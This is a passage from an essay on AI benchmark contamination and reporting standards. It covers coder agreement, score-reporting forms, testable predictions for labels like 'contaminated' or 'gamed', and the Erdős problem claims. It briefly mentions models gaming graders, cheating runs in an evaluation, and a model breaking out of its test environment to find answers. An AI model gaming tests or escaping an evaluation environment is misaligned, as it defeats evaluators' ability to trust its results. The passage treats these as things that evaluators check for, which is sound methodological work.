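where $p_o$ is how often the coders agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if each had assigned her usual mix of codes at random. Suppose both coders mark 90% of documents "absent". They would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Angulo and colleagues used a weighted version that treats "full" against "absent" as a bigger disagreement than "full" against "partial".

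The table gives the results for the 29 documents the coders had not practised on. AC2 is a similar statistic that is less affected when one code is very common. Angulo and colleagues had set 0.6 as the lowest acceptable value.

| Information about the score | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Direct contamination | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
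| Derivative contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Temporal contamination | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Distributional contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Acquired contamination | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Generating new items | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination occur because almost every code was "absent". The coders agreed that documents rarely mention these types. It is unknown whether they would agree about a document that did describe precautions against them.

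Acquired contamination is a more serious case, because both statistics are low. The coders disagreed on it 18 times, and ten of those disagreements were about whether the category applied at all. It should apply whenever a model can reach anything outside itself during the test, such as a file system, a search index or a tool. One coder marked it "not applicable" for several agent tests in which the model plainly had such access, while the other applied it to a test without tools. Partway through the study, both received the same written clarification and changed how they coded, but they still disagreed.

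The paper reports that one of the relevant documents (5%) fully described its precautions against acquired contamination. That figure could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how one resolves these disputes.

The finding that no document addressed all five types is much more secure. Across all eight pieces of information, 60% of entries were "absent" and only 11% were "fully reported". None of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight for the score that the coders examined. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers, but benchmark papers reported them more often. They suggest that a card covering dozens of tests has little room for the details of each.

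Only two people coded the documents, so their disagreements could reflect unclear categories or just how these two happened to read them. One coder later recoded five documents and agreed closely with her own earlier codes (a kappa of 0.84), which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main problem, but the other coder never did this. One of the paper's authors, who knew the hypotheses, settled the disputed cases, but only after the agreement figures had been calculated. People who review transcripts might also agree more often than people who have to infer what an evaluator did from a brief description.

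### Forms for reporting a score

Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to attach a form to each score. Its four fields cover subgroup results, the elicitation budget, contamination controls, and whether new items can be generated. For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

The form replaces the general question about acquired contamination with three narrower ones: whether the model could have found the answer inside the test environment, found it on the web, or broken out of the environment to get it. The evaluator can enter "controlled" only if she has dealt with every possibility that applies. Angulo and colleagues wrote this rule after seeing the coders disagree, and they haven't yet tested it.

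Their own example suggests that the rule is easy to break. In this record for a medical benchmark, the entry for acquired contamination is "controlled" because the evaluator had turned off network access and reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored whether the model stayed inside the test environment. Under the rule, the entry should be "unknown", and the software that checks completed forms flags it.

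The case for allowing "unknown" is that outside evaluators of closed models often can't honestly enter anything else. Requiring a definite answer on the form would penalise evaluators who admit they don't know and reward those who guess. A blank field would be no better, because readers couldn't tell whether the question couldn't be answered or was never asked.

"Unknown" is harder to justify for some types of contamination than for others. An evaluator can test for distributional contamination by altering the items, and can look for acquired contamination in her own transcripts. If she enters "unknown" for either, she probably didn't check. For direct, derivative and temporal contamination, she often needs information that only the developer has. Many "unknown" entries for these types would show where developers should provide that information.

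An evaluator could also enter "unknown" everywhere to avoid the work. The software warns about such records, but it can't check whether an entry is true, and an unsupported "controlled" would mislead readers more than an honest "unknown". Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the form could become a ritual, which would be worse than having no form.

The form would also have left out much of what readers needed to know about Sol. It doesn't cover grader gaming, and it has no field for how many runs the evaluator labelled or how she counted them. METR's three estimates are useful because it published them side by side. An evaluator who published only "11.3 hours" could have completed all four fields without revealing that treating the labelled runs differently gave over 270 hours.

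Another form, the Contamination Transparency Card, documents a benchmark rather than a score. According to Angulo and colleagues, STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, has more detailed requirements on elicitation than their form but none on contamination.

### What current reports leave out

Forms help only if people fill them in, and people often don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that collects information from existing leaderboards, benchmark descriptions and evaluation records, and shows readers what is missing. The collection has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

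At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The system checks for only a few such details, including the limit on the model's output length and the setting that controls how random its answers are. For tests of agents, it also checks for limits on the run, such as how long the agent may work, and every agent result lacked them. Half of the benchmark descriptions covered no more than 10.7% of what Reuel and colleagues wanted to see.

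On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the system didn't collect, so the figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what evaluators have written down.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely compare two independent scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues had set. Chance could explain some of these differences, since the threshold doesn't depend on how many items a benchmark has. Others may come from different harnesses or different decisions about which runs to count,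 but readers can't tell which without those details.

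## Labels fixed in advance and labels added afterwards

Before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so it can't have chosen the rule to suit the result. People who dismiss a benchmark score rarely set their rules in advance. Suppose a model scores 90% on a public test, and a critic says it memorised the answers. When the model also scores 90% on new questions, the critic says the developers overfitted it to the question format. When it does well in another format with web access, the critic says it looked the answers up.

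He could be right each time. But if he always has another label ready, he would dismiss any success, so his dismissal gives no information about the model. A label is informative only if he specifies in advance what result would make him withdraw it.

### What each label predicts

Each of the main labels implies something that an evaluator can check.

| Label | Prediction | Result that counts against the label |
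|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | The model does worse on equally hard items that were not in its training data | Equal scores on exposed and unexposed items |
| Memorised | The model reproduces test items more readily than matched texts it has never seen | The same success rate on both |
| Overfitted | The model does worse on fresh items written to the same specification | No drop beyond chance |
| Gamed | The transcript shows the shortcut, or the model fails once the loophole is closed | A transcript of honest work, and a pass with the loophole closed |

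Predictions like these sometimes fail. On new ImageNet pictures, the latest classifiers lost less accuracy than the early ones, whereas overfitting would have made them lose more.

Equal scores on exposed and unexposed items from one benchmark are only weak evidence that contamination had no effect. Training on half of a set of murder mysteries raised scores on the other half as much as on the half used for training.

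A prediction also needs a threshold. Suppose the public test has 1,000 questions and the new one has 400. For a model with a true accuracy of about 90% on both, chance alone could produce a difference of 3.5 points. If both sides agree beforehand to count only a larger drop, the critic can't call a score of 88% overfitting. The developer also can't dismiss a score of 80% by saying that the new questions must be harder, because she could have had people try both sets before the test.

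Choosing between checks afterwards causes the same problem as choosing between labels. If a critic runs five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reports any that come out positive, he will wrongly flag about 23% of clean models ($1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$). To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues require an investigator to fix the prompts, the scoring method and the acceptable error rate without looking at the scores.

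### From "could have been" to "cannot"

Written out in full, the usual dismissal of a benchmark score has six steps:

1. The answers could have been in the training data.
2. They were in the training data.
3. The model stored them and used them in the test.
4. This explains most of the score.
5. The score therefore doesn't show the ability.
6. The model therefore lacks the ability.

People often state only the first and the last. The first is true of almost any public benchmark, and it weakens a score more than developers may like to admit. Suppose a model with the ability has a 90% chance of scoring this high, and a model without it has a 1% chance if the test is clean and a 90% chance if the answers leaked. On a clean test, the score is 90 times as likely to come from an able model. If there is a 20% chance that the answers leaked, that ratio falls to

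$$\frac{0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 4.8.$$

A one-in-five chance of a leak therefore turns very strong evidence into moderate evidence. But the ratio never falls below 1, even if the leak is certain, so suspicion about the training data can't turn the score into evidence against the model.

Each middle step needs its own evidence. A search of the training data, or a sudden drop in scores at the training cutoff, can show that the training data contained the answers. Comparing results on seen and unseen items can show that the model used those answers and how many points they added. If little of the score remains after subtracting those points, it doesn't show the ability. To show that the model lacks the ability, the critic still needs a fair test that the model failed.

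### Two sceptical papers

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human intelligence is the product of a complex system that mathematics can't adequately model. Rising benchmark scores are an obvious objection, which Landgrebe and Smith answer with evidence of contamination, faulty tests and selective reporting. They allow that some high scores may be clean, but because contamination "can rarely be ruled out", they think a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. The calculation above shows that they are right on this last point.

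But a few lines later they conclude that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contain much of the material used to score them. This goes from the first step to the fourth without evidence for the steps in between. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions, but that makes scores too low, not too high.

They also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, though they acknowledge that the newer tasks are harder. If models could fix only bugs they had trained on, scores on the new benchmark should have stayed low, but the best score on its public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. Faulty tests and copied solutions make that figure unreliable too. Still, a critic who accepts the 23% and rejects the 80.3% needs a reason he would have accepted before the score rose.

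Reddy M and Karmakar, who question claims that models are smarter than people, tested the prediction that a model relying on familiar wording will do worse when the wording changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and gave the old and new versions to six models, none of them recent. Average accuracy fell by 5 points on the reworded questions, and by 7 points when the rewrite described key people or things without naming them. Four models lost between 6 and 14 points on the reworded version, but GPT-4o gained 9 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 4. GPT-4o may have gained because the new wording was its own.

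The biggest drops were in law and ethics, which Reddy M and Karmakar describe as the most contaminated domains in their earlier web search. But their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects includes neither the law subject nor the ethics subject they tested. They rely instead on related subjects such as accounting and philosophy.

In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid a word in each question and asked the models to restore it. Five models restored the exact word in 50% to 62% of cases. The paper compares this with picking words at random, but a competent reader can often work out a missing word from its context, so the right comparison is with questions the models can't have seen.

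DeepSeek-R1 never restored the exact word or reproduced a hidden answer option exactly, though it often got about half of an option's words right. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it has a "distributed" form of memorisation, even though they counted exact recall as memorisation in the other five models. A technical fault seems at least as likely. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original four-option questions right, barely better than guessing, so the software may have misread its answers.

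### Who should have to prove it?

When asked for more evidence, sceptics can reasonably reply that usually only the developer can search the training data. If outsiders had to prove contamination before anyone took it seriously, developers could protect their scores by keeping the data secret.

Sharma and Chopra accept that they can't see the training data of closed models, and argue that outsiders have to rely on public signs of what it probably contains. For their test of awkward programming languages, they counted how many public code repositories carried each language's tag. Python had 684,596, Brainfuck 2,028, Whitespace 125, Befunge-98 86 and Shakespeare 11.

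If scarce training data explains the low scores, the scarcest languages should have the lowest ones. The best results were 11.2% for Befunge-98, 6.2% for Brainfuck, 2.5% for Shakespeare and 0% for Whitespace, which does not match the order of scarcity. The counts are rough, but the mismatch suggests that each language's design matters as well as its rarity.

It is fairest for whoever makes a claim to support it. A developer who says that her model's score shows mathematical ability should explain how she kept the test out of the training data, or let someone else run the model on new problems. If she does neither, readers can reasonably give the score little weight. A critic who says only that people outside the company can't tell what the score shows needs only to point out that this evidence is missing.

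A critic who says that the model trained on the test has to show that it did. Secrecy about the training data is not sufficient evidence, because companies also keep that data secret for commercial reasons. A critic who says that the model can't do mathematics doesn't need the training data to test the claim, since he can write new problems and see whether the model solves them.

Organisations that run benchmarks can make the burden easier to meet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems used in an evaluation of GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Suppose a model solves eight of the 48. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, the chance that all eight came from the 28 would be less than 1%. But a split of six and two would not show whether access helped, so the arrangement can detect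 only a large advantage.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in 2004 as a recurring pattern in AI research. Playing chess and recognising speech both once seemed to require intelligence, and many people now regard them as ordinary computation. People who have seen this happen repeatedly may suspect that labels like "contaminated" are just a more technical way of changing the standard after a machine has met it.

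Labels added after a machine passes a test are sometimes unjustified, but people can also learn from a machine's success that the test was bad. Chess is the standard example. Chollet argues that skill at chess was only ever good evidence of general ability in people. The timing of a revision therefore doesn't show whether it was justified. It helps to ask whether the critic can describe the fault without mentioning that a machine passed, and would correct it even if that raised the machine's score. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath pass both checks, because they concerned errors in the problems and scores went up.

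Critics can also avoid the charge by saying what would convince them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test" proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. AlphaZero was a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In Sarnak's test, a theorem prover must decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous statement in number theory, from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. A model that passed could hardly have done so by recalling the literature.

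Failing Sarnak's test would show much less, because the model may have failed at something that no mathematician has done either. Pierre Deligne completed the proof of the conjecture in the 1970s using theory that other people had developed over decades.

### The same standard for people and machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how to tell whether a difference between people and machines is deep or superficial. He draws on cognitive science's distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may still make a mistake when tired, and few people would conclude that she can't multiply.

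The disqualifying labels rely on the same distinction between performance and competence, since they describe good results achieved without the competence those results suggest. A critic who uses this distinction to dismiss every success, but takes every failure as proof of incompetence, applies it only when it counts against the machine.

Another mistake is to overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The remedy is to test people too, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this properly. Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments included no human participants. People might also lose points when a law question stops naming the things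 it is about. If so, part of the drop in AI scores would come from harder questions.

Students practise on past exam papers, and examiners don't usually call their marks contaminated. Students and models should be judged by the same standard, which is how likely a test-taker without the ability would be to get the same score, but the verdicts can differ. A student can't memorise the answers to every question on the web, so practice alone is unlikely to get her 92% on a new paper. A model can store far more, so the same preparation casts more doubt on its score.

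### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

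The label "literature find" is unusually easy to test, because someone should be able to name an earlier paper that contains the solution. In these cases GPT-5 had itself supplied the paper, so the claim that it had solved open problems was false.

The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had asked GPT-5 to search for existing solutions, and it returned references. The misleading description came from people, so it doesn't follow that GPT-5 did anything wrong. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, incorrectly wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own".

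The search also took some skill. One paper uses different terminology and never mentions Erdős or his problem. Another solution was in a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in a separate paper in German. The result was good evidence that the model could find and understand mathematical literature, but Weil had made a different claim.

In another case, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced a correct proof of part of the answer but gave no reference. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. One match isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5 recalled Alon's proof or rediscovered it. Either way, the proof wasn't new, so a claim of novelty can be rejected without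 showing memorisation.

After the October episode, Bloom and others began noting on the website which problems AI searches had found no solution to. If a model later solves one of these problems, a critic who calls the result a literature find has to explain why the earlier searches missed the paper.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, and a co-author now call the counterexample and two other AI solutions a watershed.

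### Sixty-eight problems chosen beforehand

A correct solution to an open problem shows that a system can solve at least one, but not how often it succeeds. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complains that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost, the human help or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

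One remedy is First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never been online. Tao reports that expert referees passed solutions from at least one of four AI systems to seven of the ten problems in the second batch. A failure is also informative because the contributors know that each problem has a solution.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses open problems instead. Bloom had criticised treating his whole website as a benchmark, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and many of those AI had solved were obscure. He then chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, whose solutions he would consider worthy of a high-level journal if a person had produced them. This set the standard before the problems were solved, whereas his criticism alone could have looked like raising the standard after AI had met it.

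A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Astra lost a third success to the budget rule. Its prices weren't yet public, so the researchers had calculated the cost of its attempts using another model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. After recalculating, they excluded its solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the budget.

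These scores alone don't show that Astra is better than the other models, because a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight. Repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved its two problems again in all eight further attempts. With larger budgets and different setups, it also solved three others at least once, although these extra attempts don't count towards its score.

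The list also allows a fair test of the labels:

- **Contaminated.** This predicts that a solution was available before the model's training ended. Nobody knew of one in August 2026, but the episode in October 2025 showed that Bloom can miss a paper. A missed paper is less likely here, because most of these problems have had a great deal of attention.
- **Memorised.** A model reciting a stored proof should tend to give the same one each time. On a first examination, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of problem 126.
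- **Overfitted.** This predicts that Astra would do worse on equally hard open problems from other sources. Nobody has made that comparison, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the list is not a sample of all mathematics.
- **Gamed.** The model works offline, and a separate program checks that it has proved exactly the required statement without extra assumptions. The main remaining risks are a bug in the checking software or a Lean statement that doesn't match the original problem.

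Human proofs also build on known techniques, so a sceptic who still objects that Astra only recombined them would need a standard of novelty that some human proofs would meet and Astra's would not. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that solutions to open problems often recombine known techniques, and that it can take experts time to identify what is new.

Astra's failure to solve 66 conjectures is weak evidence of inability, since no person had solved them either. The Lean format also makes the test harder. According to Epoch AI's announcement, OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

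In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks solutions to 68 problems that Bloom chose before the release, so readers could compare OpenAI's successes with a list that OpenAI hadn't selected. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from the release. The 17 solutions don't give a success rate for OpenAI's model, because they come from several sources and an unknown number of attempts.

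These solutions can now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI proposes removing any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This deals with contamination, but it will also remove both problems that Astra solved in its official run. Astra will then score zero on the remaining problems, and a later model that solves just one will appear to have overtaken it.
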